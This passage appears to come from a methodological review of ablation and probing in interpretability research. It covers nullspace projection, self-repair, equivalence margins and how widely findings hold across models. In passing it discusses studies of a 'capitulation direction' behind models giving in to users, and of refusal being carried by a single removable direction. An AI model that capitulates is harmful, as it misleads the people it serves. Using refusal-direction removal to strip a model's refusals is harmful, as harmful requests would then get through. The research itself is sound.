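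Projecting out the difference of means solves the problem in this example. The averages for the two values of y are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference points along (1, 1), and projecting it out moves both averages to (0, 0). In general, this projection makes the two group averages equal, which projecting out a trained probe's direction does not guarantee. When the averages are equal, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score and, by the usual training losses, can do no better than a constant guess. Removing one direction can therefore be enough for a property with two values, if the researcher has estimated the averages accurately.

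### Refitting the probe

To find out how often a probe's direction leaves the information behind, Jiang trained a new probe after each ablation. The main experiments used small four-layer networks of five kinds: a transformer, two recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and Mamba and Mamba-2, which process text through a running state instead of attention. Each network learned one of three tasks:

- Parity: after each digit of a binary string, report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
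- S3: keep track of the order of three objects as they are rearranged, with six possible orders.
- Dyck: report how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence.

With four random seeds for each combination, there were 60 networks. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In Jiang's example of Mamba on Parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988, and for the transformer on Dyck it stayed at 1.000. On tasks with more than two answers, a new probe still succeeded even after all the directions used by the original probe were removed at once.

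On Dyck, the ablation reduced task accuracy by close to a third, although a probe refitted afterward decoded the bracket count as well as before. This matches the case in the toy example where the later layers read the first coordinate. Refitting a probe takes little compute, and it can show that a large effect is not valid evidence of necessity just as easily as it can invalidate a null result.

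### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, which repeats the ablation until nothing is left for a linear probe to find:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its direction out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats chance, or until the number of directions reaches a fixed limit.

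The researcher removes all the collected directions from the running model and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Jiang measured the damage as

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

For example, chance is 50% on Parity, so a model that falls from 100% to 60% has a loss of 0.8. The table gives averages over four seeds. A new probe at chance would score 0.50 on Parity and 0.17 on S3.

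| Task and model | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions | Accuracy of a new probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Parity, GRU | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| S3, transformer | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| S3, Mamba | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
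| S3, Mamba-2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| S3, LSTM | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| S3, GRU | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

According to the main text of *Refit the Probe*, removing a single direction on these two tasks caused losses of 0.0 to 4.9%. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the models barely use the information, but the fuller removal reverses that conclusion. The size of the reversal is uncertain because an appendix gives single-direction losses on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Even 32% is far below 95%, but for Mamba the gap is smaller and the results varied widely between seeds.

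Many of the erasures were also incomplete. Jiang allowed at most 100 directions out of 128, and in seven of the ten rows some runs reached that limit before the erasure was complete. The LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on Parity, even though a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's argument, that loss shows that the LSTM depends on the removed directions, but not that it needed the information to be present in some form. The Mamba-2 results are the cleanest, because the probe could read almost nothing after the erasure and the model lost almost all its accuracy.

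Most of these ablations were at the last layer, and the property removed was the task's answer. An output layer extracts the answer from the activations much as a linear probe does, so removing everything linear probes can detect was almost certain to destroy the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ablating a single direction can miss a dependence that must exist, but weaker evidence that the fuller method would correctly identify which intermediate information a model uses.

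In one of the four Mamba runs on Parity, removing 23 directions did not reduce the model's accuracy, although a new probe then scored only 0.514. This is surprising because at most a rescaling and the output layer came after the ablation. The rescaling may explain the result. If the activation vectors for odd and even cases still differ in length, dividing by the length can make that difference available to a linear output layer. In any case, a failed linear probe does not prove that the information is gone.

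On Dyck, removing 100 directions was too destructive to be informative, since removing random directions caused losses between 0.31 and 0.64. Removing 32 directions from the transformer caused a loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random ones. The separation was less clear for the LSTM (0.57 against 0.28).

Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity. Removing one direction at the layer with the best probe gave a loss of 0.036 in Pythia and 0.0002 in Mamba. Removing up to 256 of the 768 directions gave losses of 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while removing equal numbers of random directions gave 0.02 and 0.01. Only 4 of the 16 runs on Parity and Dyck reached chance within the limit, so these erasures were mostly partial too.

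The loss of 0.0002 in Mamba was uninformative for another reason. Jiang trained the probe on activations standardised by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. Converting the probe's direction back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. Mamba's activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so projecting it out removed very little from them.

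The choice of layer can also produce a null result. On Dyck, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last layer (99.0%), where removing its direction lowered performance by 0.7%. Removing one direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46%. A researcher who ablated only at the layer where the probe was most accurate would have missed the larger effect.

### Amnesic probing and its successors

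The method of erasing a property and then testing behaviour goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to study which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. They removed the information from BERT's final 768-dimensional representation, just before the prediction. Without removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

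| Property removed | Directions removed | Accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, but removing this information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, which an ablation of the final representation cannot detect. The result also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in the tests reported in the table. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, removing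 phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

A second control tested whether the erasure had removed too much, by giving the model the true value of the erased property as an extra input and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property could account for the damage. Accuracy recovered fully for broad part-of-speech categories. For grammatical relations between words, where the method had removed 738 of the 768 directions, it recovered only to 74%, so the erasure had probably destroyed other information.

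Barez and colleagues point out that researchers who use amnesic probing assume they can remove a property without disturbing the rest of the representation. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that removing a property by iterative projection also adds random changes to the activations, and that two alternatives are more precise. Mean projection removes the differences between group averages. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal, using a formula that changes the activations as little as possible.

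Parity has only two values, so mean projection would need to remove only one direction, while iterative projection removed between 66 and 100 on average, depending on the network. Testing the more precise methods on Jiang's models would show whether they cause the same losses. All three methods target linear information, so a nonlinear computation might still recover the property after any of them.

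### Self-repair

An ablation can also remove a component's contribution completely and still have little effect, because later components change their output and partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair and first noticed it in GPT-2-small on the "Mary and John" task, where certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. After the researchers ablated these heads, others, now known as backup heads, contributed more to the correct answer than before. McGrath and colleagues later found a similar response to the removal of whole layers in Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model, and called it the Hydra effect.

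Some of the compensation comes from heads other than backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2-small to two "negative" heads, which lower the score of a word the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts the correct name less strongly, so the negative heads lower that name's score by less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. They first computed a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the correct next token, ignoring any effect through later components. They then ablated the head by resampling its output from unrelated text. If later components did not respond, the score would fall by about the direct effect. They defined

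self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Across a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, but it was seldom complete. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, the size of that effect had no clear relationship to the damage from removing the head.

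Possibly 30% of the repair came from the normalisation of the residual stream before the output. If S and S′ are the numbers by which the network divides the stream before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. This drop is over a third smaller than the expected 0.5 because the residual stream became slightly shorter, even though no other head or neuron changed its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, resample ablation gave a ratio above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation did so on all of them.

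Rushing and Nanda found that some MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair. These neurons normally erase part of what earlier components have written, and they erase less when there is less to remove. The neurons involved differed from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have "a single clear mechanistic explanation".

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that it does have one. They propose that the later components respond to the ablated component all the time, rather than switching on in response to damage, and that an ablation only makes this visible.

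Their evidence comes from a task where a model judges a statement true or false. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m as the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), they set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The dose λ sets the neuron's value. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it takes the midpoint between that value and its partner's, so it carries no information about truth, and at −1 it takes the partner's value.

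Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation then gives λ = −2 on the true statement, well past the value for "false". On the false statement it gives λ = +2, which makes the "false" signal stronger than normal. Replacing the activation with a dataset mean of 5 gives λ = 0.5 on the true statement, so half the signal remains. An ordinary ablation therefore changes the signal by a different amount on each prompt, which may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found.

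Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They varied the dose in the core and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. They describe the contribution of a direction r by a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what r contributes when the core carries no information about truth, and γ measures how strongly r responds to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B on true statements, own was −0.33 and γ was −0.73. With these values, the line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 with the signal reversed. The neuron normally pushes against the correct verdict, but less strongly as the core's signal weakens.

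The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Of these, 52 had negative slopes, and the researchers call them counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes and passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ±0.5, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

A counterweight and a backup can look the same in an ordinary ablation. Suppose A contributes 3 to the correct answer in the intact model, and B is a later component.

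| | B in the intact model | Total | B after removing A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a counterweight | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B is a backup | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The total falls by 1 in both cases, so self-repair is 2 in both by Rushing and Nanda's definition. But with a counterweight, the small effect accurately measures A's overall influence, because B cancels most of what A adds even without an intervention. With a backup, the ablation understates how much the intact model relies on A. The cases differ in B's contribution before the ablation. The slope alone can't separate them, since a backup that takes over gradually also has a negative slope.

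The results count against a sudden switch in these directions, but they don't establish an exactly linear response or a single cause. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the line's error at ±0.5, and simple interpolation had about a quarter. The researchers acknowledge that their test shows the response is smooth, not that a line describes it best. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. Normalisation, erasure neurons and negative heads could all respond smoothly, so a shared shape is compatible with several mechanisms.

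The main study also covers only one task, and the researchers selected directions whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2-small, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. One of the negative heads from *Copy Suppression* had by far the steepest slope, which supports the counterweight account for that head. Rushing and Nanda's evidence covered ordinary text, where it remains an open question whether there is a single cause.

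### Positive controls

A null result is more convincing with a positive control, which shows that the same kind of ablation does have an effect when applied to something that should matter. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives an example from biology using Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. Researchers had treated strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

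Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships. The test used attention to predict which genes change activity when biologists suppress a particular gene. Across 280 suppressed genes, AUROC averaged 0.704 before any ablation.

| Ablation | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top 5 "regulatory" heads | 0.000 |
| Top 20 | 0.000 |
| Top 50 | 0.002, not significant |
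| 20 random heads | 0.007 |
| 50 random heads | 0.000 |
| MLP in layer 8 | 0.005 |
| All heads in layer 14 | exactly 0 |
| MLPs in layers 13 to 15 | exactly 0 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the supposed regulatory heads make no causal contribution to the prediction. The null results are stronger evidence for this because ablating layer 8 did change the score. The random heads are a less convincing control, because removing 50 of them had no significant effect.

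The exact zeros may have a simpler explanation. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablations used that score, removing heads in layer 14 or MLPs in layers 13 to 15 could not have changed it, because the network computes the attention in layer 13 before any of these. The same problem may affect the regulatory heads. Attention matches the database best in late layers, so many of the top heads may come too late to affect the score, while random heads are spread through the network.

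Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal activations, but this check would succeed even if all the changes came after the measurement. Layer 8 comes before layer 13, so its MLP is a valid positive control for ablations in early layers but not for those in layer 14. A positive control should act at the same layer as the ablation under test, or between that layer and the measurement. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, a case where the method recovers a regulatory relationship already known to be causal.

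The measure also needs room to move, which accuracy did not have in Huang's tests of GPT-2-small.

### Excluding an effect that matters

A p-value of 0.30 does not show that an effect is absent, because the study may have been too small to detect it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter before collecting the data, and then testing whether the results exclude effects of that size or larger. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect could be −δ or lower and the other of whether it could be +δ or higher, where δ is the smallest effect that matters. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

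Suppose that a change of 3 percentage points in how often a model gives in to users would matter, and that three ablations each have an estimated effect of −1 point.

| Standard error in points | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −4.3 to +2.3 | Inconclusive |
| 0.8 | −2.3 to +0.3 | No effect as large as 3 points |
| 0.3 | −1.5 to −0.5 | A real effect, but smaller than 3 points |

An ordinary significance test would classify both of the first two rows as "no effect". With this method, the 90% interval for the null result in Llama-8B runs from about −1.5 to +4.3, which excludes a fall as large as the 4.8 points found in Qwen-7B.

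The choice of the margin δ can determine whether two designs count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. As a positive control, the study also included a design that was expected to differ. It found a difference of 0.033, with a 90% interval that excluded zero, which showed that the measurement was sensitive enough to separate designs that differed.

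A margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes with a margin of 0.03, which was twice a tolerance measured elsewhere in the study. When no sensible margin is available, researchers can report the smallest margin their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this for an AUROC based on more than 11,000 paired trials, enough that even a trivial departure from 0.5 would have been statistically significant.

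A margin calculated from the data does not by itself establish equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses such margins to state which effects the data exclude, and calls a result inconclusive when the data exclude only effects so large that ruling them out is not useful. It also reports the smallest true effect that each test would have had an 80% chance of detecting, about 2.8 standard errors.

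The effect sizes reported in the single-cell study imply a 90% interval for the effect of removing the top 50 heads, from a gain of about 0.0005 in AUROC to a loss of about 0.0047. This narrowly excludes a loss as large as the one from ablating layer 8 (0.0053), but not a loss half that size. If many of the 50 heads come after the point where Kendiukhov measured the score, we could learn little about what they do even from a much narrower interval.

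## How many models a finding covers

Every ablation described so far tested for an effect in a particular model. Papers often draw broader conclusions about "language models" in general or about all models above a certain size. Whether the evidence supports those conclusions depends on the finding's coverage, meaning which models the researchers tried and in what share of them each step of the test succeeded.

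### Five counts for one finding

A study that searches for a direction and then ablates it produces five counts. For the capitulation direction, Aamir and Bin Adil had these:

| Models tried | Detection above noise | Past the gate | Past the gate and ablated | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Anyone who quotes just one of these numbers can give almost any impression of the result. All of the following statements are accurate:

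- Seven of eight models have a statistically significant capitulation direction. (Four of the seven failed the gate.)
- All three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed the gate. (Only one of them is known to use the direction.)
- Ablation reduced capitulation in half of the models where the researchers removed a direction that had passed the gate. (Half means one of two, and a third model passed but had no ablation.)
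- Ablation is known to reduce capitulation in only one of eight models. (Five of the other seven never qualified for the ablation, and one qualified but was not run.)

The Qwen-1.5B ablation doesn't belong in the table because it was the negative control. Counting it would give "one of three", which combines two models tested for an effect with one where the researchers hoped to find none.

### What a handful of successes can show

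Suppose a researcher picks three models at random from a large population and a finding holds in all three. If the finding holds in a share p of the population, the chance of this result is p³. At p = 0.29 that chance is about 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval. So success in 3 of 3 models is compatible with a finding that fails in most of the population.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* has a much longer run of successes. It reports its effect in 13 of 13 chat models, from five families and with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Solving p¹³ = 0.025 gives p = 0.75, so even this result would be compatible with failure in a quarter of the population. The same method gives intervals for other results:

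| Successes | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1% to 99% |
| 3 of 8 | 9% to 76% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% |
| 35 of 35 | 90% to 100% |

Ablation worked for one of the two gate-passing capitulation directions tested, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such ablations work. The success is still evidence about Qwen-7B, because the uncertainty about that model depends on the number of questions, not the number of models.

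These intervals assume that the researcher reports every model tried. If a finding holds in 30% of models, it will hold in all three models chosen in advance only 2.7% of the time. But a researcher who tries eight models has a 45% chance of finding it in at least three, and could then report only those three. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless the paper gives the number of models tried.

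### Models with common ancestors

The intervals also assume that the models are independent draws, which they are not. Most open language models are transformers with similar designs, and their training data probably overlap heavily. Models in one family usually have more in common, and some share weights.

Meta made Llama-3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, which means cutting parts out of the larger network and training what remained. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the weights and identified which blocks of the 8B model probably supplied the smaller models' starting values. After pruning, Meta used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. According to PyTorch, the machine-learning software project, the larger models were the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

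The three Llama models in the capitulation study are therefore a parent and two of its descendants. Their AUROCs rose steadily with size, but Aamir and Bin Adil warn that the smaller models may have inherited part of their structure from the 8B model. Three separately trained models might have differed more. The five Qwen2.5 models had separate pretraining runs, so they are better evidence about the effect of size, although the same company trained all five.

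Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this kind of dependence. If n models come in families of m, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of ρ, the models carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twelve models in four families of three, with ρ = 0.5, count as six. Unfortunately, a study in which every model succeeds can't estimate ρ, because nothing varies. The best it can do is calculate the extremes. If the 13 chat models in the refusal study were independent, the lower limit would be 75%. If models in the same family always gave the same result, there would be only five independent successes, and the limit would fall to 48%.

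### What population the models represent

Even a perfect correction would not show which population of models the percentage describes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of instances would look like. Companies and research groups built the existing models for their own purposes, so they are not a random sample. A result found in 13 popular chat models could apply to popular chat models of that period, to all transformers, or to some group in between.

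Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that the single-direction refusal result did not extend to a later reasoning model, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found it less reliable in four reasoning models than in earlier chat models. Neither finding contradicts the original 13 successes, since none of those models was a reasoning model. Testing more chat models from the same period would not have revealed this limit.

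### Five ways to share a mechanism

To count the models that share a mechanism, researchers also need a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model has no special relationship to head 3 in another. Directions are even harder to match. Two models may have residual streams of different widths, and even when the widths are equal, the coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond. Trott proposes five senses in which components of two models might match.

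| Sense | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job, wherever it is |
| Developmental | It appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Its weights or activations have a similar geometry |

Trott considers only the functional sense strictly necessary, and ablation tests that sense most directly. The claim that 13 models have "a refusal direction" is functional. It means that the same procedure finds a vector in each model, and that removing this vector has a similar effect on behaviour.

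Trott's own experiment examined two of the other senses, with models that differed as little as possible. He used Pythia, a family of open research models in which four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) come in nine versions that differ only in their random seed. Trott looked for "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. At 16 points in training, he measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token, averaged over sentences from ten English stories.

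In all the models, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve, fitted to the strongest head in every model at every checkpoint, explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads put more of their attention on the previous token. The heads' location was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across sizes the heads tended only loosely towards the middle layers.

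The agreement in timing is somewhat less impressive than 95% makes it seem, because any two quantities that start near zero, rise once and then level off will follow similar curves, and the study had few checkpoints after step 1,000 to reveal differences. Trott deliberately chose a very simple behaviour, reasoning that if nothing generalised here, there would be little hope for complicated circuits. Trott also measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so it is unknown whether they do the same job in every model.

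*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern with attention heads involved in resolving ambiguous words. Across seeds of the smallest Pythia model, the ability developed in a very similar way, but the layer containing the key heads varied. A head's position is therefore unlikely to carry over even to a copy of the model trained from a different seed. A researcher who ablates the head at the same position in a second model and sees no effect has learned very little about whether that model has the mechanism. The search has to be repeated in each model, with a null distribution and gate specific to that model.

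### Three steering methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three published methods for changing a model's behaviour by changing its internal computation. The original studies had each used only a few models, while the retest used up to 36, from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The three methods are not ablations, but they all rest on claims about how transformers work internally, and the retest is a rare measurement of how often such claims hold in new models.

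The first method, DoLa, assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers. It computes what the model would predict from an early layer and favours words whose probability has risen since that layer. Its inventors had tested it only on first-generation Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the best settings for each model, accuracy rose in two (from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B, and from 23% to 26% in Pythia), stayed the same in five and fell in three. On a second test, of factual statements in news text, Pythia got worse with DoLa. Only Llama 1 7B showed a clear gain on both tests, and it was the only one of the ten from the model family in the original study.

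The layer-by-layer probabilities in some of the models suggested a reason. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low through most layers and then rose sharply at the same layer, so there was little in the early layers to contrast with the final prediction.

The other two methods are meant to compress a task into a single vector. A model shown five countries with their capitals will usually give the capital of a sixth. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer. Researchers insert either vector into a prompt without examples and check whether the model now performs the task. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation, and compared the accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five worked examples. The table gives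 the share of model-task combinations that reached each level.

| Method | Half of the five-example accuracy | 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The figures for the best settings are probably too high, because each is the best score from many combinations of layer, strength and number of heads. But part of the improvement is legitimate, since some models needed a stronger vector or more heads than the standard settings allow. In one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total. A method can therefore appear to fail in a new model because researchers kept settings that suited the old one. But if they adapt the settings freely for each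 model, they are more likely to succeed by chance. A fair comparison runs the same search on every model and on a null baseline.

This study tested each method on at most 36 models. It tested DoLa on ten, and left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector test because of software changes. The percentages in the table count combinations of a model and a task, so 52% doesn't mean that function vectors work in half of the models. They could work for most tasks in some models and for hardly any in others.

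Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, type of attention and several other features, and found no pattern that predicted where the methods work. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Otherwise, a model's specifications gave little indication of whether a result from another model would hold, so researchers had to test the model itself.

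### An effect that appears during training

One model name can refer to several sets of weights. A developer first trains a base model to predict text and then trains it further to follow instructions. A mechanism may exist at one stage but not at another.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether chat models can detect a vector for a concept, such as "bread", when it is added to their residual stream. The researchers injected 500 concepts, one at a time, at layer 37 of 62 in the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported an injection in 39.0% of these trials and in none of the trials without one.

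The researchers then ablated the later MLP blocks one at a time, replacing each block's output with its average from runs without an injection. Ablating the MLP in layer 45 caused the largest drop, from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that significantly raised the rate of reported injections when they copied its output from a run with an injection into one without. Removing whole attention layers had little effect. In the base version of the same model, the effect was not concentrated in one layer.

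The ablation in the base model is by itself weak evidence that the mechanism is missing there. The base model claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one, so it had no genuine detection for an ablation to reduce. A better comparison uses a feature in layer 45 that promotes the answer "no". In the instruction-tuned model, this feature is most active without an injection and less active the stronger the injection is. That response is much weaker in the base model.

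Snapshots of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, helped narrow down when the ability appears. The next table gives the rate of reported injections in trials with an injection minus the rate in trials without one.

| Training stage | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning on example answers | −11.5 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | +9.8 |

The researchers repeated the second stage themselves, starting from the first snapshot, and obtained +14.4. Further training on only the better answers gave −13.5, so the comparison between answers seems to matter more than their content.

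The study's claims are based on different sets of models. The ability appeared in several models, including Qwen3-235B. The evidence about training stages comes mainly from OLMo, with a smaller experiment on Gemma. The circuit analysis, including the ablation in layer 45, covers only Gemma. The abstract describes the circuit as "absent in base models", but the circuit analysis included only one base model.

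### Many models or a few good tests

When the total number of questions is fixed, testing more models makes the estimate for each one less precise. The ablation in Qwen-7B used 150 questions and had a standard error of about 1.8 points. Splitting those questions among eight similar models would have left about 19 for each and raised each model's standard error to about 5.1 points (1.8 × √8). An effect of 4.8 points would then have been smaller than one standard error and could not have been detected reliably in any single model.

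The average over all eight would still have a standard error of about 1.8 points, plus any contribution from real differences between the models. The broad study would therefore be better at detecting effects that most models share than effects that only some have. If the ablation reduced flips by 4.8 points in every model, the broad study would detect it about as well as the narrow one and would support a much more general conclusion. If only one of the eight models showed that reduction, the average effect would be 0.6 points, and the broad study would almost certainly miss it.

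Testing more models cannot correct an error that every test repeats. The directions that turned out to track the letter C instead of the idea of something expected would probably have replicated in any model that can answer multiple-choice questions, and thirty-six replications would have made the wrong label look well established. Testing more models also cannot make up for a missing control, because an ablation without a random direction for comparison is equally ambiguous in every model.

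A sensible compromise is to do the most demanding work, with all the controls, in one or two models, and then repeat a single decisive test in others, with the gate and the analysis fixed beforehand. The choice of the other models matters as much as their number. Reblitz-Richardson compared four models and noticed that those whose refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm seem to make the decision later, or to leave it open to revision. But the models also differed in family, size, tokeniser and type of training, so a difference between families would explain the pattern equally well. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the link as a hypothesis and suggests varying one factor at a time, for example by comparing two versions of one base model, only one trained to reason at length.

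A finding also needs testing on varied prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) created 32 variants of four standard tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or subject matter, and searched for a circuit on each variant separately. In 136 pairs of variants across three models, a circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. Even when both circuits worked on both variants, they typically shared only about 54% of their combined connections. A result tested in ten models with only the "Mary and John" sentences may therefore depend on that one sentence pattern.

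### Whether one model is enough

Evidence from one model can be enough if the claim is only about that model. Trott borrows terms from psychology to distinguish idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Trott argues that interpretability is mostly nomothetic in its aims, since researchers hope to find circuits that recur across models, but agrees that purely idiographic work does not need to generalise.

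Some questions about a single model matter a great deal. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how that model works, and results from 13 others are at best background. One model is also enough to refute a universal claim or to show that something is possible. The ablation in Gemma shows that at least one model detects injections partly through a particular MLP block, which would remain true even if no other model did so.

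The drawback is that findings about one model go out of date. Developers replace their models often, and the example of Gemma shows that further training can create a mechanism that the earlier version lacked. Researchers could automate the search and rerun it on every new model. Trott replies that they would still need general concepts to describe what the circuits it finds have in common. That is a good reason to keep working on a theory, but it doesn't count against rerunning the tests. For a safety decision, an ablation in the model itself is better evidence than a generalisation from its predecessors.

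### Failed, inconclusive and missing models

A model can be missing from the list of successes for several reasons, and a paper that reports them all as "did not replicate" omits most of the information. The capitulation study has examples of nearly all these reasons.

| Outcome | Example | What readers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data to tell | Qwen-0.5B, with 17 usable questions | The sample size |
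| Detected, but failed the gate | Llama-3B | The score and the gate |
| Passed the gate, not ablated | Qwen-14B | The reason, and who decided when |
| Ablated, no clear effect | Llama-8B | The interval, and the effects it excludes |
| Never considered | Llama models between 8B and 70B | The limits on the choice of models |

The most important gap is the missing ablation in Qwen-14B, which Aamir and Bin Adil list among their deviations from the plan. They skipped it because of a spending limit, which is fairly harmless because the limit didn't depend on what the ablation would have shown. If researchers skip a model because early results look disappointing, the results from the remaining models will be too favourable.

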